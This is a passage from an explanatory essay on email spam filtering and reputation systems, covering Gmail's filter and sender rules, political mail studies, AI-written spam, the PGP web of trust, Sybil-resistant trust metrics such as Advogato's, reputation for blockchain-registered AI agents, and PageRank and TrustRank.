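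Secrecy hurts honest senders, who can't tell what they did wrong. For some years, those who sent enough mail could look up Google's rough rating of their domain or IP address, which was bad, low, medium or high according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. In 2025 Google announced that it would retire the ratings. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* gives three reasons: most senders could do little with the ratings, the ratings were slow to change, and they could mislead because reputation is only one of many factors. These are fair points, but the replacement mostly shows whether senders follow Google's rules, not how Google rates them.

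Other mail servers can't use the scores either. According to Metro, Taylor wished in the paper that a third party would offer something similar to everyone. In 2007 Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, said he would love to use any reputation data Google published, because the only public sources were still the old blocklists.

Singaraju and Kang designed RepuScore to let organisations pool their evidence about senders. Each organisation counts the good mail and spam it receives from every sender and reports the result to a central authority, which combines the reports into one score for each sender. An attacker could set up many fake organisations to report good mail from his own domain (a Sybil attack), so the authority ignores reports from any organisation whose own score is below a threshold. A test on 20 days of records involved only five domains. *An Architecture for Reputation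 Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) later set out an internet standard for exchanging reputations. Gmail's scores, which rest on far more evidence than any such group of organisations could gather, have remained inside Google.

### Google's results

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and malicious software, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. These figures make the best case for central filtering. They imply that at most about 15 million unwanted messages a day reach Gmail inboxes, fewer than one for every hundred users. The blocklists in the 2008 Michigan study were far less effective.

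Both figures come from Google, and only Google sees what its filter blocks. They also leave out false positives, and a filter that blocked all mail would stop 100% of spam. Outside measurements of false positives are scarce and old. In 2006 the email marketing firm Lyris subscribed to many legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to arrive. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports that Gmail wrongly filtered 2.97% of them, down from 44% a quarter earlier, while Microsoft's Hotmail wrongly filtered 18.2%. Lyris had an interest in showing that filters block newsletters, but the drop from 44% to 3% in three months suggests how much a single adjustment by one provider can affect senders.

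Google has also used its position to change how other people send mail. Since February 2024 it has set rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these bulk senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and let people leave a marketing list with one click. They should keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, or 30 complaints per 10,000 delivered messages. A domain that reaches the volume threshold even once is permanently treated as a bulk sender. In November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks the rules.

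The complaint rate can be misleading because it counts only messages that reached the inbox. People seldom report mail already in the spam folder. If Gmail delivers all 10,000 of a sender's messages to the inbox and 30 people complain, the rate is 0.3%. If it puts 8,000 in the spam folder and 4 of the other 2,000 recipients complain, the rate is 0.2%, and the sender appears to be doing better. Google warns on its help page that a very low rate may mean that most of the mail is going to spam.

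The rules had a large effect on authentication. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by Valimail, a company that sells authentication services, reports, citing Google, that 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages were sent to Gmail users in 2024, a drop of 65%. That reduction equals about 5% of the 5.5 trillion messages Gmail would block in a year at its stated rate. The figure also measures authentication, which spammers can adopt, so it doesn't show how much less spam people received.

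Google asks senders for a DMARC record but accepts one that tells receivers to take no action against forged mail, and many senders have done only that much. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found DMARC records on 458,467 of the most popular domains in July 2026, but only 46.9% of them told receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that failed the check. More than 58,000 domains had published the same one-line record requesting no action, which does little to stop anyone from forging the domain's name.

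### Who still runs a mail server

Berezin's main finding is that the share of popular domains running their own mail server fell by about half, from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% by 18 July 2026. The 2016 figure covers the domains that accepted email in a list of the million most popular. Google handled incoming mail for 21.8% of the domains in 2026 and Microsoft for 16.8%, together 38.6%, and the next largest named provider had 1.9%. The 2016 and 2026 figures come from different lists of popular domains, and a company that uses an outside service under its own server names appears to run its own server. Neither problem is likely to explain so large a fall. The figures count domains, so they don't reflect the enormous number of people with a plain Gmail or Outlook address.

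Some owners gave up their own mail servers because other servers stopped accepting their mail. Carlos Fenollosa, who had run his own server since 1999, explains in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022) why he moved to a large provider. He had set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC and the other recommended records, got full marks from a public testing tool, and used the same IP address for ten years without sending any spam, but his messages still went missing. He blamed public and private blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, and said that large providers delete some mail without telling the sender. He also accused them of doing this to stifle competition, but partly withdrew the accusation in a footnote.

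Fenollosa describes only his own experience and doesn't say which providers lost his mail, but his proposals are sensible. Providers would block an address for ten minutes after a first offence, a day after a second, then a week and a month, so that an owner who wasn't sending spam could recover. They would also stop blocking neighbouring addresses, send a daily notice of what they had deleted, and let operators prove they were legitimate with paperwork or a fee. Google now gives some notice by returning an error code when it rejects mail for breaking its rules. But its FAQ offers a route to human help only to bulk senders who meet every requirement, which excludes people who just write to their friends.

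In *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007), Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, responded to plans by American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued that the fees were unnecessary because a good reputation system can deliver mail from honest high-volume senders without penalizing charities, mailing lists or start-ups that can't afford to pay. As evidence, he cited eBay, which had earned its reputation score through careful sending alone.

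A system that learns from recipients' clicks has little evidence about small senders, because someone who sends ten messages a day gets almost no clicks compared with eBay. Google's help pages support this, since they list sending too little email among the reasons for a delivery recommendation, and the dashboards may show no data for low volumes. Small senders therefore depend on other evidence, such as the reputation of their IP address, which they often share with strangers or inherit from a previous owner.

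By contrast, a small operator in the 2019 thread remained convinced that a good system doesn't need to be big. He had run box67.com, a mail service for a few friends and family, and built an allowlist from the names of sending servers. The list recognised 90% of the legitimate mail, so SpamAssassin could misclassify only the rest. He still closed the experiment and moved to Gmail, partly because Gmail's filter looked better and partly because his collaborator had taken another job.

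His reasons suggest that filtering drew people to Gmail as well as driving them away from their own servers. Convenience must have mattered too, since Google sells business email in a bundle with its other office software, and someone has to maintain a private mail server. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Patringenaru 2021) reports on a University of California San Diego study, which found that more than a quarter of the domains that stopped running their own mail between 2017 and 2021 moved to Google or Microsoft, and the rest to other providers. Either filtering or convenience could explain these moves, since any established host spares a domain's owner both the maintenance and the difficulty of getting mail delivered.

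DNS records can't show why domains moved to large mailbox providers, because Berezin counted where domains receive mail and Fenollosa's trouble was with sending it. A firm can keep its own server for incoming mail and pay a relay service to send its outgoing mail. Convenience and better filtering probably account for most of the move, though exclusion is a serious problem for hobbyists and small organisations. Two companies can now set terms for everyone who writes to their users, whatever the cause. In the first 60 days of 2024, as Google's deadline arrived, Valimail saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication records.

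### Political mail in the spam folder

The loudest complaint about Gmail's filter came from the US Republican Party. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University had opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for emails from Joe Biden, Donald Trump and 234 candidates for Congress, and tracked what arrived between July and November 2020. They left the mail alone in some accounts. In others they moved all of it from the inbox to spam, or all of it from spam to the inbox. The Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* gives the results.

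| Accounts | Republican emails marked as spam | Democratic emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, user does nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Gmail, user moves inbox mail to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gmail, user moves spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |
| Outlook, user does nothing | 75.4% | 95.8% |

Yahoo also marked more Democratic than Republican mail as spam, by 14.2%. Since the accounts had signed up for all of these emails, every one in the spam folder was arguably a false positive, and by that measure Outlook's filter was far worse than Gmail's for both parties. When Gmail users moved messages out of the spam folder, the gap between the parties shrank from 59 points to about 5, but doing the same on Outlook or Yahoo made no noticeable difference.

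The study can't show why the gap existed. A filter that learns from clicks will reproduce any difference in how campaigns send mail and how recipients react to it. Iqbal and colleagues couldn't see how many other users had reported each email or how long each campaign had been sending, and they wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the providers had set out to influence voters. Google objected that the study used only 34 Gmail accounts, with four in each group that moved or read mail, and ignored whether the campaigns had authenticated their messages. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the objection about authentication is a good one.

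Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail's spam filter amounted to an illegal corporate gift to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint and, according to the news report quoted on Election Law Blog, accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. Doyle's *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* reports that, in a separate decision, the commissioners let Google test a programme that exempted political mail from automatic filtering and left users to mark what they didn't want. One Democrat voted with the three Republicans.

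The Republican National Committee sued Google over Gmail's spam filter in October 2022. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of the case on 16 January 2026. The committee had argued that an email provider is a common carrier, like a railway, and must take everyone's messages. The court found the comparison a poor fit. It held that the committee could not sue under California's civil rights law, because it wasn't a Gmail user and had never tried to become one. The court also said that a legal duty of care towards senders might discourage useful spam filtering.

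As with Spamhaus and e360, the courts never ruled on whether the filter had treated the sender fairly. The committee had two pieces of evidence besides the study. Its mail had stopped going to spam once it sued, which is suggestive, though other things changed in the weeks around an election. Its complaint rate was also within Google's limits, but this is weak support because the rate leaves out mail in the spam folder. Goldman, a law professor who thinks the claim of partisan bias was never credible, suggests that Republican emails may have looked more like spam.

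The ruling matters beyond politics because most people harmed by a filter, like the committee, have no contract with the provider that rejects their mail. Gmail's users do have a contract and could leave, but they seldom find out what they haven't received.

### AI-written spam

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught. The researchers calibrated three AI-text detectors on emails from before ChatGPT and used the most precise one for their estimates. They estimated that by April 2025, AI wrote at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment. The sample includes only emails Barracuda detected, so it can't show how much AI-written spam gets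 through.

Attackers seem to use AI mostly to write cleaner text and more versions of it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, and that spammers appeared to be testing different wordings against filters. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and remove errors. Multiple versions of one message are a particular problem for Gmail because, according to Taylor and colleagues, one layer of its defences works by clustering.

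Mailbox providers have performed poorly in tests with AI-generated email. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* reports an experiment with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, in which Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also marked 58% to 66% of the legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so much of its success came from flagging most emails whether or not they were phishing. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes earlier work in which AI rewording reduced the detection rates of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint.

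These figures probably overstate the danger to Gmail's users. The test used only 63 messages, and it mainly measured the part of the filter that examines the message itself, because a researcher's test email has no other recipients who might report it. A real campaign goes to thousands of people, and their complaints lower the reputation score of the sending domain or address however well the text reads.

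Reputation does not protect against a criminal who sends a few messages from an account with a good reputation. Taylor and colleagues had already described spammers who opened thousands of accounts at respectable free services and paid people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Targeted messages also need fewer recipients to be worthwhile. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested targeted phishing on 7,700 people in 2026, using a program that searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. Nearly three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, which did equally well whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the gain came from the personal details. A filter that counts complaints gets little evidence when each message is different and goes to one person.

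## Webs of trust and the problem of fake accounts

The recipient of a targeted phishing email could still ask whether anyone she knows vouches for the sender. Users of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, have vouched for one another this way for decades, and the term "web of trust" comes from their network.

### How PGP users vouch for keys

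A PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, and a private key, which decrypts it. Anyone can also create a key and label it with somebody else's name, so a sender needs to know whose key she is using. Users therefore check each other's keys, often face to face, and attach a digital signature to the ones they have checked. Hansen (2019) gives an example in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*. He has met John Hawley, and Hawley has met H. Peter Anvin, so Hansen can pick out the key that Hawley signed from all the keys labelled with Anvin's name.

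Hawley's signature records only that the key is Anvin's. Hansen must decide for himself whether Hawley checks carefully before signing, and his software stores that decision on his own computer. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes the default rule in GnuPG, a widely used free PGP-compatible program. GnuPG accepts a stranger's key if a chain of signatures leads to it and the user fully trusts everyone along the chain to check carefully, or if at least three separate chains lead to it. No chain may be longer than five keys.

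Large numbers of fake accounts achieve little against this rule. If Mallory invents 10,000 people who all sign a false key for Bob, Alice's software ignores their signatures because she has never marked any of them as careful. Ulrich and colleagues considered such an attack unlikely for this reason. But people who sign a PGP key vouch only for its owner's name. A spammer can have a properly signed key, so a web of trust meant to keep out bad content needs people to vouch for conduct as well.

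### Why most keys stayed outside the web

PGP users can upload their keys to keyservers, public directories that copy one another's contents. Ulrich and colleagues analysed the whole collection from December 2009. Of its 2,725,504 keys, only 325,410 were still valid and had either signed another key or received a signature. For most keys, a stranger had no chain of signatures to follow.

Even the 325,410 signed keys did not form one web. Ulrich and colleagues found 240,283 groups in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other, but more than 100,000 of these groups contained a single key. The largest had about 45,000 keys, or 14% of the signed keys and under 2% of the whole collection. Its members could check one another's keys and about 92,000 others. Most people outside it could check very few. A post on the cryptography mailing list (2013) put the largest group at about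 53,000 keys four years later, so it had grown slowly.

The core was also less useful to its members than its size suggests. The best-placed key could reach only 40,100 others within GnuPG's limit of five steps, even if its owner trusted everyone along the way. About a third of the core's members had signed fewer than three keys, so they often depended on a single chain. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from a certification service already in the core. The German publisher Heise ran one that had signed 23,813 keys. This shortcut is sensible, but it adds a central authority to a system meant to do without one.

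Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer, concluded that the web of trust was "inherently broken", according to a report quoted in the discussion of *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019). He thought that only some technical people could understand it, that it didn't scale, and that it published a map of who had met whom and when. He preferred software that remembers the first key it sees for a correspondent. Lemmer-Webber was more hopeful and blamed the tools, saying that nobody had built a good interface and that joining in meant attending a "key-signing party". Both explanations fit the figures. Vouching took effort, and most users had little to gain from it until many others had done the same.

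### The signature flood of 2019

The keyservers let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key, and they never deleted anything. Their designers had feared that a government would force an operator to replace a dissident's key with a false one. If that happened, the altered server would compare its directory with the others and restore the original.

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers used this design against Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two prominent contributors to PGP software. Hansen's key ended up with nearly 150,000 signatures. The keyservers could handle that many, but GnuPG slowed down so badly that it became unusable for anyone who downloaded the key or whose software had to check a signature Hansen had made on someone else's key. Hansen warned that attackers could do the same to the key of a Linux distributor, whose customers would then be unable to verify their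 software updates.

The attackers succeeded by sending GnuPG more vouches than it could process. The flood didn't trick anyone into trusting a false key, since GnuPG gives no weight to signatures from people the user hasn't chosen to trust. A vouching system can itself be spammed with vouches, so its users need some way to refuse them.

PGP's developers had known about the weakness for more than a decade. Nobody felt qualified to overhaul the keyserver software, and every operator would have had to adopt the new version separately. Hansen thought the network could not be saved and told users to switch to a new server outside it. The lack of a central authority had protected the keys from governments, but it also meant nobody could remove the bad signatures.

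### Why a score needs a starting point

Each PGP user decides whom to trust, but website operators usually want one answer for everybody about which accounts may post. Fake accounts can distort the obvious method, which is to average the ratings that accounts give one another. Suppose 50 honest people give a seller an average of 2 out of 5. If the seller creates 1,000 fake accounts that all give him a 5, his average rises to 4.86.

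*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarises three results that explain why this is so hard to prevent. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. For example, a site could make every account solve a puzzle that takes a computer one hour. An attacker with 100 computers could still pass as 100 people, and an attacker with one computer could add a fake account every hour. The test would work only if everyone had similar computers and took it at the same time.

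Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A symmetric function scores an account only by the pattern of ratings or vouches around it. Ruderman's *A comparison of two trust metrics* (2004) gives the intuition. An attacker can create a double of every account on a site and have the doubles vouch for one another exactly as the real accounts do. A symmetric function must then give the double of the most trusted member the same score as the member herself, because the pattern around each is the same. To tell them apart, the site needs information from outside the network, such as a list of accounts it trusts at the outset. Cheng and Friedman also proved that some functions that start from trusted accounts do resist the attack.

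Friedman and Resnick showed that newcomers must accept poor treatment where new names are easy to create. A site that relies on trusted seed accounts treats newcomers this way, since an account that nobody vouches for gets no trust. The owners of the unsigned PGP keys were in that position, and most of them were presumably honest.

### Advogato and a limited supply of trust

Raph Levien tested a way of using seeds on Advogato, a website for free software developers that he launched in November 1999. In *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* (2002), he called it a "testbed implementation" of his doctoral research. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and a program used these certificates to work out who could post articles and comments. Levien had developed the underlying method for checking keys, a problem PGP users also faced, and had published it in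 *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998).

The simplest rule accepts everyone connected to the seed by a chain of certificates. It fails as soon as one member is deceived, because the fake account she certifies can certify a million more. Requiring several independent chains delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. In his draft thesis, *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), Levien showed that if such a system accepts an honest account that has only three certificates, an attacker who controls the three certifiers can get any number of fakes accepted, one after another. The attack works because the system judges each account separately.

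Levien's program judged all accounts together and made them share a limited supply of trust. It worked in three steps:

1. Each account gets a capacity that depends on its distance from the seed. On Advogato the seed had a capacity of 800, accounts one or two certificates away had 200, and accounts three away had 50.
2. Trust flows out from the seed in whole units. An account uses one unit to be accepted and can pass the rest to accounts it has certified, as long as the total doesn't exceed its capacity.
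3. The program finds the flow that gets the most accounts accepted.

Suppose an attacker deceives three members, each with a capacity of 6, into certifying his fakes. Trust can reach the fakes only through these three. Each uses one unit herself and can pass on at most 5, so at most 3 × (6 − 1) = 15 fakes get in. In general, the limit is the sum of (capacity − 1) over all deceived members. The attacker can have his fakes certify one another as often as he likes, but this only changes which of them receive the 15 units.

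| Rule | Result with 1,000 fakes | Result with 1,000,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (50 honest ratings averaging 2, fakes give 5) | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Accept everyone connected to the seed | 1,000 fakes accepted | 1,000,000 fakes accepted |
| Levien's flow metric, three deceived members of capacity 6 | At most 15 accepted | At most 15 accepted |

This protection has drawbacks for honest members. All trust comes from the seed, so a seed with a capacity of 800 can support at most 800 accepted accounts, and a growing site has to keep raising the limit. Honest accounts whose only certificate comes from a deceived member compete with the fake accounts for that member's few units of capacity. As Levien acknowledged, a new certificate elsewhere in the network can also cause an accepted account to lose its place.

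Levien reported that Advogato had more than 1,000 active accounts and extremely little trolling or spam, which he called "strong anecdotal evidence" for the metric. That description is about right. The site was small and served a specialised audience, so spammers may have had little interest in it. It closed in 2016.

Advogato's seed was hard-coded in its software. Levien called this a concern, though it had caused no trouble, and suggested letting users choose their own seeds. Whoever picks a single site-wide seed strongly influences who gets accepted, which creates a risk of capture. PGP avoided this problem by making each user their own seed, but that required work most users never did.

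### Where Levien's limit breaks down

Ruderman found a flaw in the limit. It uses members' capacities after the attack, which an attacker can raise. Suppose that the capacities at successive distances are 400, 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. The attacker deceives one well-placed member with a capacity of 400 and 400 outlying members with a capacity of 1 each. The outlying members have nothing to pass on, so the limit should be 399 fakes. But the attacker gets the well-placed member to certify one of his own accounts, then uses that account to certify the outlying members. They are now two steps from the well-placed member, so their capacity rises to 25 each. The limit becomes 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

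The figure of 9,999 is an upper limit. The well-placed member can pass on only 399 units, so the attacker would reach that limit only if honest accounts also sent plenty of unused trust to the 400 outlying members. Still, the attack breaks the link between what the attacker spends and what he can gain.

Matt Brubeck, replying to Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, suggested that Levien's proof might hold if deceived members certify only fake accounts, rather than any account the attacker names. Ruderman answered that the attacker can still go through an account of his own, as in the example, with at most four times the effort, and Brubeck agreed. A version of Google's PageRank with a trusted seed avoids the flaw because its limit depends on scores from before the attack.

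Ruderman also questioned Levien's choice of capacities, which was based on the assumption that members near the seed are much harder to trick. He saw little reason to think that someone four steps away is four times harder to trick than someone five steps away.

A fake account could easily win trust on Advogato. Somebody opened one called "rms", the initials of the free software leader Richard Stallman, and 288 members certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site. One of them was fairly sure that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway because he thought Stallman deserved the honour. The account's owner could then have certified other accounts.

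Members had other reasons to certify people who hadn't earned it. Certificates were public, so members could feel pressure to rate their friends highly. Advogato also used them to decide whose diaries to show each reader, which encouraged members to certify entertaining writers. Levien's later chapter *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics* concludes that the metrics achieved their goals but that their assumptions need to match the real site. A certificate was supposed to mean that someone was a competent developer, but members often used it to mean something else.

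### Limiting fakes per attack edge

Other researchers set limits based on the number of attack edges, the links between honest members and fakes. SybilGuard, from 2006, uses links between people who know each other. Each member sends a route along a random series of links and accepts a stranger if their routes cross. Honest people's routes usually cross if their network is well connected, but a fake's route can reach honest members only over an attack edge. Each member also fixes in advance which link a route will take next, based on the link it arrived on. All routes that enter over the same attack edge therefore merge into one path, which limits how many fakes can use that edge. SybilLimit, its 2008 successor, lets in far fewer fakes per edge because its limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest members, while SybilGuard's grows slightly faster than the square root.

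Prost describes a related method, SybilRank, in which the operator of a social network starts short random walks from accounts it already trusts and favours the accounts where the walks end up. The method becomes less reliable as the number of attack edges (links between honest members and fakes) grows. Suppose honest members have 10,000 links among themselves and 5 attack edges, spread evenly. A ten-step walk then has roughly a 0.25% chance of reaching a fake. With 2,000 attack edges, the chance is roughly 61%, and the method can no longer separate the two groups well.

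People often create those edges themselves. Advogato's fake Stallman account alone had 288. Even if there are few such edges, the methods also assume that honest members are well connected to one another. According to Prost, Schoenebeck and colleagues found that attacks on the outskirts of the network defeat methods that look for a thin connection between the honest and fake regions. An honest member there may have only one or two links to everyone else, so fake accounts that connect to her look much like her real friends.

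In the PGP data, many keys belonged to groups of 10 to 100 that were poorly connected to the core, such as people who had signed one another's keys and nobody else's. A random walk from the core would seldom or never reach them. A club of 50 honest people looks the same as 50 fakes from the pattern of signatures alone, so a strict method would shut out both.

### Reputation for AI agents on public blockchains

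ERC-8004, a recent attempt to build reputation without seeds, is a standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents, programs that act on their owners' behalf and may hire and pay one another. The records are kept on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers copy so that nobody can quietly change an entry. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon afterwards on other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or an operator authorised by the owner can rate it. A rating consists of a number and optional tags that identify what the number measures.

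*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, later updated) reports 530,266 agent registrations and 505,567 feedback submissions on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Only 21,872 addresses, the blockchain equivalent of accounts, submitted that feedback. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, and on Gnosis a single address wrote all of them. Someone who checked only whether an agent had feedback would miss this concentration. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also shows concentration early on, with 980 ratings from 197 addresses.

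In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three of the blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They traced where each reviewer's first money came from and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
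| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money suggests, but doesn't prove, that accounts are connected, since unrelated people can get their first coins from the same place. But the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same tags, which looks more like automation than customers' opinions. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task to show that the reviewer had used the agent.

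An attacker could ruin an agent's score with a single rating, because the standard accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸ and its built-in summary takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

Restricting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 would stop this trick but leave the average cheap to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker needs *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) ratings of 100, rounded up, to raise the average to *t*. The cost of the attack therefore grows only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. Raising an average of 80 to 90 takes 10 more ratings for an agent that has 10, which would cost about 3 cents on Base, and 1,000 more for an agent that has 1,000, which would cost about $2.70.

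Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average, limiting how much each reviewer counts, and giving more weight to reviewers who can show evidence of a transaction. The median would withstand a single absurd rating, but an attacker who supplies more than half of the ratings can control it. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, 1,553 fake ones would cost about $4 at Base's median price. A limit per reviewer would make the attacker use more accounts, which cost almost nothing. Giving more weight to reviewers with evidence is the most useful of the three, provided that faking a transaction costs real money. Shen and colleagues also favour making reviewers harder to fake, by requiring deposits or proof that each is a person.

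The standard's designers had warned that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, and the built-in summary requires the reader to specify which reviewers to count. They expected other services to build reputations for the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found no such layer in place. A public ledger can show that somebody submitted a rating and that nobody has altered it since, but without a trusted starting point, a reader still can't tell which reviewers to count. Shen and colleagues wrote that a registry whose feedback comes from a few dozen addresses "offers no more assurance than an empty one".

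The registry was a harsh test because it had little real business. Among agents on Base that Xiong and colleagues could match to payments, the median had received 70 cents. Shen and colleagues suspect that many people registered in the hope of getting the free tokens that blockchain projects sometimes give early users. A marketplace with many paying customers would have more honest ratings to dilute the fake ones, but by the formula above, those ratings would protect it only to the extent that fake ratings cost money.

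*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the open average with a limit much like Levien's, measured in money. Each agent extends a limited amount of credit to others, and a payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to seller have enough unused credit. The system reserves that credit until the buyer gives feedback, then releases it if the feedback is good or neutral and uses it up permanently if the feedback is bad. If honest agents have extended two $10 links to a fraudster, they can have at most $20 at risk with him and all his fake accounts, even if the fakes extend thousands of dollars of credit to one another.

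An attacker could also pose as a buyer and leave bad feedback to use up honest agents' credit. But he can do this only through credit he earned by paying honest sellers, and a cap on path length limits the damage per dollar he has paid. In tests based on eight months of Ethereum transactions and simulated activity, losses stayed within this limit with up to 10,000 fake accounts.

The credit starts from a set of seeds called TrustRoots, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest. A new seller gets its first link by paying a TrustRoot a fee, similar to the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered. This lets honest newcomers join without knowing anyone, but it also lets in fraudsters who find the fee worth paying.

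## Web search: links as votes and Google's spam rules

In web search, PageRank is a form of vouching that treats each link as a vote for the page it leads to. Google alone counts the votes and decides which ones to ignore.

### How PageRank counts votes

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, by Brin and Page, presented Google as a prototype covering at least 24 million pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, by Page, Brin and colleagues (1998), explained PageRank by imagining a person who surfs the web at random. She usually clicks a random link on the page she is reading, but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of her time she spends on it.

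The score of a page *p* is

*r*(*p*) = α × Σ [*r*(*q*) ÷ ω(*q*)] + (1 − α) ÷ *N*

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The factor α, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link. Each page therefore passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets the same small amount regardless of its links.

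Suppose the web has three pages. A newspaper links to a blog and a museum, the blog links to the museum, and the museum links to the newspaper. PageRank gives the newspaper 0.388, the blog 0.215 and the museum 0.397. The newspaper and the blog each have one incoming link, but the newspaper scores almost twice as high because its link comes from the highest-scoring page, which links to no other page, while the blog gets only half of the newspaper's vote.

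### Link farms

A spammer only needs to raise one page's PageRank, and can do so by building a link farm, a large set of worthless pages that all link to that page. If the page links back to them, the score circulates and grows. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) recalled in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that people had first thought PageRank highly resistant to spam, because a small change to the links in one part of the web hardly affects scores overall.

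With *k* farm pages, the promoted page scores (1 + α*k*) ÷ [*N*(1 + α)]. The average score is 1/*N*, so a farm of 1,000 pages lifts the promoted page to about 460 times the average with no outside links. This is a Sybil attack that uses pages instead of accounts. PageRank gives every page the same starting amount, so it is a symmetric function of the kind that Cheng and Friedman proved cannot resist such attacks.

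Spammers also get links from honest sites. Some post links on unmoderated message boards. Some set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix manuals, that other sites link to and that contain hidden links to spam. Others buy the domain name of a defunct organisation and inherit its links. One example in Google's spam policies is casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

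### TrustRank and its 178 seeds

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, of Stanford, and Pedersen, of Yahoo, proposed TrustRank, which gives the fixed part of the score only to seed sites that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from the seeds along links by the same rule as in PageRank. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust shrinks with each step from a seed because pages farther away are less certain to be good. A page with hundreds of links passes little trust through each one because its owner probably chose them with less care.

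The table shows the results of both methods on the three-page web after a spammer adds a page of his own and a farm of 1,000 pages. The museum is the only seed. In the last column, the spammer has also left a link to his page in the blog's comments.

| | PageRank, no spam | PageRank, link farm | TrustRank, link farm | TrustRank, link farm and comment link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.388 | 0.0012 | 0.384 | 0.263 |
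| Blog | 0.215 | 0.0006 | 0.163 | 0.112 |
| Museum | 0.397 | 0.0012 | 0.452 | 0.309 |
| Spammer's page | – | 0.458 | 0 | 0.171 |

Under TrustRank, the farm gives the spammer nothing until an honest site links to it. After that, the farm sends trust back to the spammer's page, which then outscores the blog that linked to the farm. But the size of the farm no longer matters, so ten pages work as well as ten million. To gain more, the spammer needs more or better links from honest sites. On the real web, a comment link would also pass on much less trust than in this example, because it would be one of many links on a page far from any seed.

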